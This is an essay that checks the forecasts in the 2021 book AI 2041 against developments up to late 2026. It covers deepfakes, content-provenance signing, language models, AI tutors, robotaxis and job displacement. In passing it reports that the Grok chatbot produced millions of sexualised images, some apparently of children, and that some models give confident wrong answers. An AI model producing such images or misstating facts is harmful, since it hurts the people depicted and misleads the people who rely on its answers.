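# AI 2041 by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan: its forecasts compared with the generative AI boom

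## What does AI 2041 forecast, and how can it be checked before 2041?

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* is a September 2021 book of ten short stories and ten essays about artificial intelligence (AI). Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction novelist, wrote the stories. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist, wrote the essays, in which he explains the technology behind each story and forecasts how far it will have advanced by 2041.

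Lee earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University, held senior posts at Apple and Microsoft, and was president of Google China before starting the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Chen has written more than 100 stories, according to The Wire China, and has worked at Google, the Chinese search company Baidu and a virtual-reality start-up. Hernandez recounts in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment* that a story Chen co-wrote with an AI model won a Chinese literary magazine's competition in 2019. Lee had developed the model, which imitated Chen's prose.

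### How Lee and Chen made the book

Lee began with what he calls a "technology map". For each technology he estimated when it would mature, how long companies would need to gather the data for it, and how easily they could turn it into a product in a given industry. He also allowed for regulation and other obstacles. Chen then invented characters and plots to fit the map. Every chapter opens with a short note from Lee, followed by the story, and ends with Lee's commentary, a longer analysis.

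In the opening chapter, "The Golden Elephant", for example, a Mumbai family signs up for an insurance scheme in which an AI adjusts the premium according to the family's behaviour. The father gives up smoking after reminders from the app. When the teenage daughter tries to get close to a classmate, the premium goes up. In his note, Lee presents the story as a lesson about deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data. He says that a system that optimises only one goal can do harm along the way, and that a company holding so much personal data is a risk in itself.

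Each story is set in a different city, as the review blog Mal Warwick on Books points out, and the stories move roughly from basic to advanced technologies. The plots can be lurid. In "Quantum Genocide", a rogue scientist in Munich takes revenge with autonomous weapons, according to the summary that the Computer History Museum's *AI 2041* (2021) gave for a talk by Lee.

| Story | Setting | What happens | What Lee's commentary covers |
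|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Elephant | Mumbai | An insurance AI interferes in a girl's romance | Deep learning, big data, finance |
| Gods Behind the Masks | Lagos | Fake video serves entertainment and deception | Computer vision, deepfakes, biometrics |
| Twin Sparrows | Seoul | Orphaned twins grow up with contrasting AI tutors | Language processing, GPT-3, education |
| Contactless Love | Shanghai | A life without physical contact after a pandemic | Health care, robots |
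| My Haunting Idol | Tokyo | A fan summons a pop star's "ghost" to solve his murder | Virtual and augmented reality, brain-computer interfaces |
| The Holy Driver | Sri Lanka | A young man steers distant vehicles by remote control | Autonomous vehicles, smart cities |
| Quantum Genocide | Munich | A scientist seeks revenge with autonomous weapons | Quantum computers, Bitcoin security, weapons |
| The Job Savior | United States | A firm finds work for people whom machines replaced | Job displacement, basic income |
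| Isle of Happiness | Qatar | A magnate tries to engineer his guests' happiness | Personal data, privacy |
| Dreaming of Plenitude | Australia | A carer looks after an ageing scientist amid abundance | New economic models, the future of money |

### The two rules behind the forecasts

Lee says in the introduction that he builds the stories on technologies with a "greater than 80-percent likelihood" of arriving by 2041. He also says he avoids speculating about fundamental breakthroughs and relies "mostly" on extrapolating from existing technology. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, counted more than 70 innovations to which Lee attached the 80 percent figure. Lee bases his confidence on four decades in AI research and product development, on managing $3 billion of technology investments, and on advising governments. He concedes that he may have overestimated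 or underestimated some of the technologies.

In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live in the Next 20 Years*, a *Time* essay published on the day of the book's release, Lee (2021) expected automation to replace most blue-collar work and robots to do almost all household chores. AI would displace routine office jobs such as telemarketing and entry-level accounting, and would assist lawyers, journalists and research analysts in their work. Most manufactured goods would cost little more than their materials. Lee thought all this was possible without new science because he estimated that AI had penetrated less than 10 percent of industries. He expected the spread of existing AI to take up most of the twenty years.

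The book's exclusion of breakthroughs matters more than the percentage for judging its forecasts, because it suggests which way they will err. If a breakthrough happens, a forecaster who left it out will have predicted technologies too late and been too confident about what machines cannot do. The forecasts could also be too early, because a technology that seems to need only refinement may turn out to need a new idea and arrive late or not at all.

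It is also unclear what counts as a breakthrough. The design behind today's chatbots comes from a 2017 paper by a small team at Google, and Lee's commentary on "Twin Sparrows" discusses GPT-3, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in 2020. To the extent that the boom after 2021 came from enlarging and refining such models, Lee's rule allowed him to predict it, and any shortfall in his forecast came from how he extrapolated.

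### From the book's release to ChatGPT

GPT-3 is a large language model, a type of neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast quantity of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. In training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use an enormous amount of it. A network that predicts text well enough can also write, answer questions and reason in language. Lee explains in a foreword to the 2024 paperback that engineers previously built a separate model for most tasks, using data that people had labelled by hand. Generative AI is the wider term for systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request.

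In September 2021, few people outside the technology industry had used anything of the kind. In the summer of 2022, three image generators, DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, let the public turn typed descriptions into pictures. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, that November, fourteen months after the book appeared. It gained 100 million users within months. Lee admits in the same foreword that he had not known "how explosive it would be".

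### What reviewers and later readers made of it

The first reviewers judged the book mainly as literature and popular science. In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, Wolfe said he was generally sceptical of pairing stories with science essays but enjoyed this pairing. He praised Lee's prose and the strict focus on a twenty-year horizon. His complaints were about the fiction. He found the climax of "The Holy Driver" no more high-tech than an ordinary film car chase, and some scenes contained exposition that he could hardly tell apart from Lee's commentary.

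Robbins, in the magazine *The World of Chinese*, thought the book largely succeeded as a primer but that Chen told too much and showed too little. He also thought it left out the use of AI by "corrupt and self-serving tyrants", and that Lee's remedies for inequality and lost jobs started out concrete but became fanciful. Zhao (2022) placed the book in a "Golden Era" of Chinese science fiction. Hernandez called the book boosterism and objected that Lee and Chen dismiss the bleak futures as worst cases while offering remedies that are bleak themselves, such as the simulated jobs given to displaced workers in "The Job Savior".

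The paperback carries praise that the publisher selected from large newspapers. The *New York Times Book Review* called it "a good book to start arguments with", the *Wall Street Journal* called it "an inspired collaboration", and the *Financial Times* found its picture engaging and alarming. The bibliographic database Author Wars lists Amal El-Mohtar as the *New York Times* reviewer in December 2021, and also lists a piece by Stephen Marche from February 2024. Penguin Random House now sells the book as the work of two people who understood AI's potential "long before the advent of ChatGPT".

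Wolfe, Robbins and Hernandez did not test any of the book's dates or probabilities, which was reasonable in 2021. No research institute, academic journal or forecasting group appears to have scored its forecasts since then, and the existing attempts are personal blog posts.

One of them, *"AI 2041" by Kai-Fu Lee – Are We Still on Track?* (2025), rates AI tutors well ahead of schedule, health care and job losses on track, and regulation far behind. It paraphrases the predictions loosely, gives no sources for its figures and lists Sora, a video generator, among the tools already in use in schools. The other, *AI 2041: What Could the World Look Like?* (2026), is more careful, though its writer says they have very limited experience in technology. It concludes that Lee and Chen were often right about where AI was heading but too cautious about how soon it would get there. The blogger argues that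 they imagined AI at work inside industries and institutions and did not foresee that hundreds of millions of people would talk to it directly before most of those institutions had changed. This reading is plausible but rests on a general impression of the book, not a count of its forecasts.

Lee's assessment of his own forecasts can't replace an independent check. In May 2024, he called a separate forecast of his, that AI would displace 50% of jobs by 2027, "uncannily accurate", though it still had more than two years to run (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50% of jobs*).

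### How to score the forecasts now

If each forecast has an 80 percent chance of coming true, as Lee's figure implies, then on average eight in ten should come true and two should fail. If the forecasts are also independent of one another, all ten would come true only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Five or more failures would be a bad sign, since the chance of that is only about 3 percent. Across 70 innovations, about 14 should fail. Because Lee wrote "greater than" 80 percent, his forecasts should do a little better than this.

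A single confident miss proves little. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked forecasts that AI experts had made in 2016 and found that one set held up very well, with one exception. The experts had been 90 percent sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by the time of the check, and it had not.

Most of Lee's forecasts, however, depend on the same few things: deep learning, more data and cheaper computing. Many of them will therefore come true together if AI advances faster than Lee assumed, or fail together if it stalls. This makes ten correct forecasts about one fast-moving technology weaker evidence of foresight than ten in unrelated fields.

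The calendar causes a different difficulty. In December 2026 only about a quarter of the book's twenty years have passed, and what that means for a forecast depends on its type:

- An arrival forecast is a claim that something will exist or happen by 2041, such as robots that do almost all household chores. Events can confirm it early, but it cannot fail before 2041.
- A limit forecast is a claim that something will not happen by 2041. An example would be a forecast that nobody will have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the book defines as AI that matches human intelligence in every way. A limit forecast can fail early, but nothing can confirm it before 2041.

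A simple hit rate in 2026 would mislead, because arrival forecasts can so far only have come true or remain open, while limit forecasts can only have failed or remain open. Lee will therefore look right in every settled case if only arrivals are counted, and wrong in every settled case if only limits are counted. His 80 percent figure covers only the technologies he expects to arrive, and he gave no such number for the limits.

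The commentary is a fairer place to look for forecasts than the stories. The 80 percent applies to the technologies in a story, not to its plot, and a scene that needs three independent technologies at 80 percent each has only about an even chance of being possible. Chen's details were never predictions. In "The Golden Elephant", for example, a company scans the surviving palm leaves of India's ancient fortune tellers in 2025, and it would be unfair to count that as a failed forecast by Lee. Lee describes the last four stories as possible variations, meant to show that the future is still open, and Chen hoped that his fiction would raise more questions than it answered.

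Even there, some claims are easier to check than others. There is no agreed way to test Lee's statement in *Time* that AI will "know us better than we know ourselves". Other claims may be too safe to earn much credit. The State of AI Report's *Predictions*, a scorecard for an annual review of the field, lists 69 forecasts, most of them for the year ahead, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits, its success rate is 48 percent, compared with Lee's 80, but it favours specific and unlikely events. Its editors note that a forecaster could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. A correct forecast deserves less weight if most experts already agreed with it in 2021 than if they doubted it.

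Lee's judgment of pace should be scored separately from whether his forecasts came true. If a technology he forecast by 2041 arrived in 2023, the forecast is a hit, but he may still have misjudged how fast the field was moving. As a rough test, suppose that each technology had an 80 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and that this chance was spread so that a technology yet to arrive was equally likely to do so in any given year. About a third of the arrival forecasts should then have come true by December 2026, or fewer if technologies need time to mature. A much larger share would suggest that Lee's dates were too late. A single early arrival is weaker evidence, because Lee could have written "by 2041" whether he expected the technology in 2025 or in 2040. It shows that he misjudged the pace only where he gives an intermediate date, or where he describes as the state of the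 art in 2041 something that people were already using a few years after he wrote.

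## Did deepfakes, language models and AI tutors arrive as the book described?

Within two years of the book's publication, anyone with an internet connection could generate realistic pictures, question a chatbot and try an AI tutor. Lee had therefore picked the right technologies, but he understood some better than others.

### Deepfakes: the forger and the detective

In "Gods Behind the Masks", an underground political group in Lagos presses Amaka, a young video producer, to make a deepfake to manipulate opinion in the city's ethnic politics. The group threatens to release a fake video of him kissing another man, but he refuses in the end, according to an online summary of *AI 2041*.

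Lee's commentary explains deepfakes through one method, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a passage that readers copied into Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, he describes a pair of neural networks, a forger and a detective. If the aim is to produce pictures of dogs, training goes roughly like this:

1. The forger turns a list of random numbers into a picture, which at first looks like static.
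2. The detective receives a mixture of real dog photographs and the forger's output. It gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the picture is real.
3. The training program adjusts the detective so that real photographs score higher and forgeries score lower.
4. The program then adjusts the forger so that its next pictures will score higher with the improved detective.
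5. The cycle repeats many thousands of times. The developers then keep the forger and usually discard the detective.

The version that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 trains both networks on the same quantity, E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], where D(x) is the detective's score for a real picture x, G(z) is the picture the forger makes from random numbers z, and E means an average. The detective is trained to raise this quantity and the forger to lower it. If the forger were perfect, the detective could do no better than score every picture one half.

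This design explains much of Lee's pessimism about detection, because any better detector can, in principle, be used to train a better forger. In *2041 envisioned*, a 2021 interview with the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Lee called this an arms race that depends on computing power.

Most of the image generators that became popular in 2022 instead use diffusion, which needs no detective network. Developers take a real picture and add random noise in small steps until only static remains. The picture at step t is x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where x_0 is the original, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. They train one network to estimate ε from the noisy picture by reducing the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure static and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, while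 a typed description guides each step. Generation takes longer than with a GAN because the network runs many times. But training is more stable and the results are more varied, since a GAN's forger network can get stuck producing a few kinds of picture that fool the detective network.

Lee described GANs, which were about to lose their lead to diffusion models. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, by the OpenAI researchers Dhariwal and Nichol, had already appeared in May 2021, four months before the book came out. Lee's forecast still held because it depended on forgeries getting better, and the technique mattered little.

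### What people have done with them

Lee concluded that "everything digital can be forged", including recorded speech, security camera footage and video evidence in court. Some of these forgeries have already appeared. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video of a witness. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and all the other colleagues were fake.

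The book's forecast of deepfakes came true early, but it was not daring, because the lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had been warning of much the same thing since 2018.

The overall scale of deepfakes is hard to establish. The British government has circulated a figure of 8 million shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023, but the 2025 figure is a projection. Evidence about particular kinds of harm is better. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The threat against Amaka, a humiliating fake of a private person, is therefore closer to the usual abuse than the political plot that drives the story is.

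Deepfakes did less damage to elections in 2024 and 2025 than the story might lead a reader to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. A more alarming fake appeared days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, when a false news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won by a landslide. But one failed attempt in a rich country with trusted broadcasters is weak evidence of what a similar video could do in a place with recent ethnic violence, the danger Chen chose to write about.

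### Scanning for fakes and signing real photographs

According to a review by getAbstract, a book-summary service, the book predicts that by 2041 anti-deepfake software will do what antivirus software does now. Lee told ITU that all websites must scan for deepfakes, and that some would still get through.

Deepfake detectors exist, but they perform much worse on material from the internet than on the datasets researchers use to build them. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) gathered fakes that circulated in 2024 and ran leading open-source detectors on them. Compared with earlier tests, a standard measure of accuracy fell by about half for video and by nearly as much for audio and images. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. One likely cause is that detectors learn the traces left by particular generators, and new generators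 leave different ones.

The comparison with viruses is also imperfect because an antivirus program can look for code that has already turned up elsewhere, whereas a new deepfake may match nothing on file. A website must therefore rely on probabilities. Suppose it receives a million videos, 1 percent of them fake, and its detector is right 90 percent of the time for both real and fake videos. It will catch 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 99,000 genuine videos, so eleven out of every twelve alarms will be false. Some platforms have settled for a narrower task. In October 2025, for example, YouTube began offering its paid creators a tool that searches new uploads for altered versions of their own faces. The forecast of scanning across the whole web remains open.

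The alternative is to prove which pictures are real. Lee thought cameras and phones could authenticate every photo and video when it is taken, using a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. He wrote that this "will not arrive by 2041", because every device would have to take part and blockchains were too slow. He gave ITU a slightly different forecast, saying the upgrade would take 20 years, or until about 2041.

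Some cameras already sign photos at the moment of capture. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021, and its standard needs no blockchain. The camera computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate, and changing even one pixel breaks the match. Leica released the first camera with this feature in October 2023, and in 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phone began signing every photo taken with its camera app.

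Universal signing is a long way off. Billions of older devices cannot do it, and a signature is useless if the website where people see the picture removes or hides it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying C2PA credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, in a description that viewers had to open. Signing can also go wrong. Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates in 2025, after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture that it had not taken.

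One of Lee's two obstacles, blockchain speed, has thus disappeared, but the other remains. It is too early to judge his forecast of a limit, but it will probably hold, partly because his standard was every photo from every device. A looser standard, with most new phones signing their pictures, could be met well before 2041. Even if every device signed its photos, this would not "eliminate deepfakes" as Lee hoped, because a signing camera can photograph a fake on a screen.

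### Language models: one problem at a time?

Lee was quicker to see what language models might become. Wolfe noted that in the commentary on "Twin Sparrows", Lee expects language processing to grow explosively "over the next several years", one of the few forecasts in the book with a date earlier than 2041. Lee suggested that a more evolved GPT-3 could become a platform on which "tens of thousands of smart developers create amazing apps". In his foreword to the paperback of *AI 2041*, written in mid-2023, he quotes this line and says that this happened.

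Lee predicted that growth in the use of GPT-3 would feed on itself, with useful apps drawing in more users and developers. This did happen, but the forecast was less bold than it now looks, because OpenAI had already announced in March 2021 that tens of thousands of developers were building on GPT-3 and that more than 300 applications used it. By October 2025, OpenAI counted 4 million developers and 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. More than a billion people now use AI.

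Elsewhere in the book, Lee describes a much more limited technology. In the first chapter's commentary, he writes that deep learning needs huge amounts of relevant data, "a narrow domain" and a concrete objective function, a formula that measures how well the system is doing. If any of these is missing, "things may fall apart". He repeated the point while publicising the book, writing in *Time* that AI's power lay in "single-domain tasks" and in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club that "AI learns one problem at a time".

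General-purpose models contradicted the requirement for a narrow domain. The same model can now draft a contract, fix a computer program and explain a poem. The requirements for data and a concrete objective held up well, the latter at least in the first stage of training, when the training program minimises −log p(next word | all the words before it), averaged over the text. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.) Predicting the next word in a physics textbook, a court judgment and a joke requires some grasp of all three, so this one objective produced a broad range of abilities, whereas Lee seems to have assumed that a precise objective implied a narrow skill.

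Lee's narrow-domain claim was already out of date when he published it in 2021, and he had the evidence to see this. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, the magazine editor Gardels asked him about the limits of deep learning. Lee replied that GPT-3 picked up some notion of context from unlabelled text, and that such systems kept improving with more data and computing power. GPT-3 could already translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic from a few examples in the prompt. Lee's error was therefore more in his reasoning than in his timing, and it made the book's argument that AGI was a dozen breakthroughs away look stronger than it was. In the foreword he assigns single-domain systems to an earlier era, "AI 1.0", without mentioning that two years before he had described all deep learning as single-domain.

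### Confident errors

Lee also says in the foreword that chapter 3 pointed out the problem of "hallucinations", answers that are confident but wrong. He used that term in 2023, after it had become common. He was aware of the weakness at the time, though, since he told Gardels that the technology's answers were often as good as his own and sometimes "just nonsense".

The problem has outlasted several generations of models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often they guess on those they cannot answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October 2026 comparison, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort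 and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59 percent therefore gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer 12 times. The test uses deliberately hard questions, so the share of errors in everyday use should be lower. The gap between 4 and 59 percent suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model, and that greater ability does not automatically remove it. Guessing is a serious problem in an AI tutor because a pupil is the person least able to spot a wrong answer.

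### The twins and their tutors

"Twin Sparrows" follows two orphaned brothers at a South Korean academy where children design their own AI companions. Mind Matters' *What If Your Schooling Meant an AI Telling You What To Do?* (2021) describes the plot in detail. The competitive Golden Sparrow has Atoman, a superhero that turns lessons into games with rewards. His withdrawn, artistic brother, Silver Sparrow, has Solaris, a shapeless, amoeba-like creature. Different families adopt the boys. Golden Sparrow's new parents keep upgrading Atoman to push him harder, and Atoman invents a girl for him to compete against. His marks rise, but he gets worse at getting on with people. Silver Sparrow's parents treat the technology as one part of his upbringing, and he learns empathy.

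In the commentary, Lee divides the work between AI and a human teacher. The AI sets exercises at each child's pace, marks them, answers questions and adapts the material to the child, for example by turning sums into basketball problems. Lee wrote in *Time* that it would notice a pupil's eyelids drooping and make sure each student mastered a topic before moving on. The human teacher is responsible for critical thinking, creativity, empathy and teamwork. In a television interview, Amanpour and Company's *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2021), he said that AI could teach a course and give an exam while the teacher became "more of a mentor/coach". He told ITU that the method would keep children learning with the techniques Facebook and TikTok use to keep people clicking.

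Basic AI tutors arrived early. Khan Academy, an education charity, launched a tutor built on GPT-4 in March 2023, eighteen months after the book, and OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. Lee also told ITU that toys like Barbie would come to life and hold conversations. Mattel, which makes Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025. A companion that stays with a child from the age of three, reads the child's face and adapts over many years is a much larger undertaking than an ordinary chatbot.

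### Do students learn more?

Controlled trials of AI tutors have had mixed results, largely because the tutors were designed differently. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Half took one lesson at home with an AI tutor while the others took it in a well-taught interactive class, and the groups swapped for the next lesson. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students typically spent less time on the lesson. The instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor in advance, which made errors less likely. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they did not measure how much the students remembered a month later, and Harvard undergraduates are unusually good at studying alone.

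*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. The researchers assigned classes to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hint-giving version by 127 percent. The students then sat an exam without any AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI, while the hint-giving version largely removed the harm but produced no clear gain. Many students had simply asked for the answers, and they did not think they had learned any less.

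This result supports the book's warning about systems that optimise a single goal, although in Chen's story Atoman pushes Golden Sparrow too hard, whereas the chatbot made the Turkish students' work too easy. Their practice scores rose but they learned less, so a school that judged the software by completed exercises would have considered it a success.

A third trial comes closer to Lee's division of labour. Google's LearnLM team and the British education company Eedi ran it with 165 pupils at five secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted before a pupil saw it and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing. Pupils who had this help solved the first problem of the next topic 66 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for pupils helped only by human tutors. With so few pupils, the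 difference might be due to chance. The tutors' role also differed from the one in Lee's commentary, where he expected humans to leave the teaching to AI and concentrate on character and values.

Lee was right that AI tutors would arrive, and they came early enough that 2041 looks like a cautious date. His stronger claim, that they would become children's "most effective teachers", remains open. The favourable results come from tutors that teachers had prepared or supervised, in trials that lasted between a few lessons and a school term. Trials that short could miss the kind of harm the book describes, since Golden Sparrow's marks improve quickly but the damage takes years to show.

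## How do the forecasts on driverless cars and jobs stand?

Lee expected fully driverless cars in about twenty years and thought AI would take routine jobs first. By late 2026, driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week in California alone, and several kinds of jobs he had called safe were among those under the most pressure from AI.

### The gamer in Colombo

In "The Holy Driver", a mysterious Chinese project recruits Chamal, a cocky young gamer in Sri Lanka, to play a driving simulation. He soon tops the training centre's rankings, and technicians start giving him missions, some outlandish, such as an alien invasion, and others disturbingly realistic, such as a terrorist attack that breaks up the roads. In the excerpt that *Motor Trend* printed from Lee and Chen (2022), he begins to suspect that the game is real. He is steering real cars far away, including one caught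 in a natural disaster. 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* likens this to operators in Las Vegas controlling drones in Syria.

The premise follows from the main obstacle to full autonomy in Lee's commentary. This obstacle, in getAbstract's summary, is the difficulty of training a car for every situation it might meet. Lee gave an example in a December 2021 talk, *Kai Fu Lee: A.I. vehicles are 20 years away*. He said that no company has recordings of babies and puppies crawling across a street, so a car has no data from which to learn to tell them apart.

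Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set areas and conditions, while a Level 5 car can go anywhere a person could drive. In *Time*, Lee wrote that autonomous cars would eventually prevent 90 percent of road deaths. The cars would warn one another about a burst tyre, pass two inches apart without touching, and offer other cars five cents to let a hurried passenger through. Cities would provide roads designed for autonomous cars.

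Lee estimated dates for these stages in talks in 2021. In June he told a Chinese AI conference, in *飞奔的AI时代* ("The Speeding Age of AI"), that Level 5 might come after twenty years. In October he said in *“AI 2041” Co-Author Kai-Fu Lee Talks About AI’s Sweeping Future* (Flannery, 2021) that cars without a steering wheel, accelerator or brake were "at least 10, if not 15, years away". In December he said Level 5 was probably about twenty years off, perhaps more. He expected developers to spend the first ten years on easier settings, such as motorways and fixed bus routes, and then work on robotaxis.

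That order was already out of date. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In September 2025, Amazon's Zoox began carrying the public in Las Vegas in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Four years earlier, Lee had forecast a wait of "at least 10" years, but he was talking about replacing the human driver completely, and Zoox's vehicles work only in set areas.

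### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Figures from the California regulator show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week (analysed in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

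Other companies are harder to compare. Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, mostly in China. Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene, so those first rides did not count as Level 4. Lee was right to doubt Tesla's earlier promises. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls on his blog that when Elon Musk forecast a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020, Lee said he would eat them if that happened.

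The cheap travel that Lee promised has yet to appear. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, Hubbard notes. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown.

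Lee's forecast on safety looks promising but is far from confirmed. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. The study included very few such crashes, so the true reduction could be noticeably smaller or larger.

Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A 90 percent cut would bring this to 0.12. If the expected number of deaths is λ, the chance of none is e^−λ, which drops to 5 percent when λ is about 3. A fleet would need to drive about 2.5 billion miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.12 × 100 million) to show with 95 percent confidence that it had reached Lee's figure.

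Lee's forecast was also about all road deaths, which depend on how many cars are driverless. Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet by city, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars. That is roughly one in 80,000 vehicles in the United States, too few to affect the national death toll.

### Ordinary roads and human helpers

Lee told a conference in November 2021 that he "firmly" believed autonomous driving would require modifying highways and cities, according to Mind Matters' *COSM 2021* (2021). In his June speech, he had said that Western countries wanted to leave their roads as they were, while China was willing to make motorways "talk" to cars and to put pedestrians and traffic on separate levels.

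Waymo managed without any of this. Its cars use cameras, radar, lasers and detailed maps to drive on ordinary streets alongside human drivers. Some Chinese cities did install roadside sensors and computers, but the early benefits had little to do with self-driving. Xinmin Weekly (2022) reported that in central Baoding, near Beijing, Baidu's system had cut a congestion index by 6 percent while the number of vehicles grew by 7 percent a year. The improvement came from better-timed traffic lights, which help human drivers just as much. The magazine also reported that Baidu planned to expand Apollo Go to 65 cities by 2025, but the service had reached only 22 by October of that year.

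Smart roads might still help driverless cars spread, but they can't make a car Level 5, because a Level 5 car must also cope with roads without that equipment.

Chen's story has held up better than Lee's timetable. A Waymo car that needs guidance can send a question to a human helper, who might tell it which lane is open. The car's software continues to drive, whereas Chamal, in Chen's story, steers remotely. Waymo told US senators in February 2026 that some of its helpers work in the Philippines, an arrangement close to the one Chen imagined. In the story, remote drivers take over in a disaster, but during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo had too few helpers. With the traffic lights dark, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that replies were slow, and some cars stopped in the street.

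Level 4 therefore arrived well before Lee expected, without the new roads he thought it needed. Level 5 remains an open question. Lee had reasoned that a car must learn each rare situation from data, but Waymo chose where its cars drive and had people on call, so it could start without solving that problem.

### Which jobs Lee thought were safe

"The Job Savior" is set in San Francisco among firms that find work for people whom machines have replaced, such as bookkeepers and insurance underwriters. In the commentary, which Big Think excerpted, Lee argues that routine and entry-level jobs will go first because AI is good at finding subtle patterns in large amounts of data. For example, an AI system can weigh thousands of facts about a loan applicant in milliseconds, while a human loan officer looks at a handful.

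Lee lists three abilities that AI lacks and "will likely still struggle to master even in 2041". The first is creativity, which for him includes strategy, common sense and thinking across fields. The others are empathy and dexterity, meaning precise physical work in unfamiliar places. He sorts jobs by how routine they are and how much human contact they involve:

| Type of job | Lee's example | Lee's forecast |
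|---|---|---|
| Routine, little contact | Telemarketer, insurance adjuster | AI takes over entirely |
| Routine, much contact | Teacher | AI marks and drills, the human mentors |
| Creative, little contact | Scientist | AI tools amplify human creativity |
| Creative, much contact | Senior executive | Humans "will shine" |

In his summary of *AI 2041* for the Next Big Idea Club, Lee added analysis to the list of safe work. He had expressed a similar view in 2017, when he said that people would turn to making art because art and beauty were "very hard to replicate with AI" (Gershgorn, 2017).

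Generative AI reached much of this supposedly safe work first, including illustration, writing and document analysis. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the tech industry. Customer service fits Lee's theory well, but graphic design and much of marketing are creative work.

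The theory failed because Lee treated creative work as the opposite of pattern-finding. Developers could train models cheaply on the enormous quantities of text, pictures and code online, but there is no comparable record of how people wash dishes by touch. Lee would have predicted the order better from the availability of data, which he stressed elsewhere, than from his division between routine and creative work.

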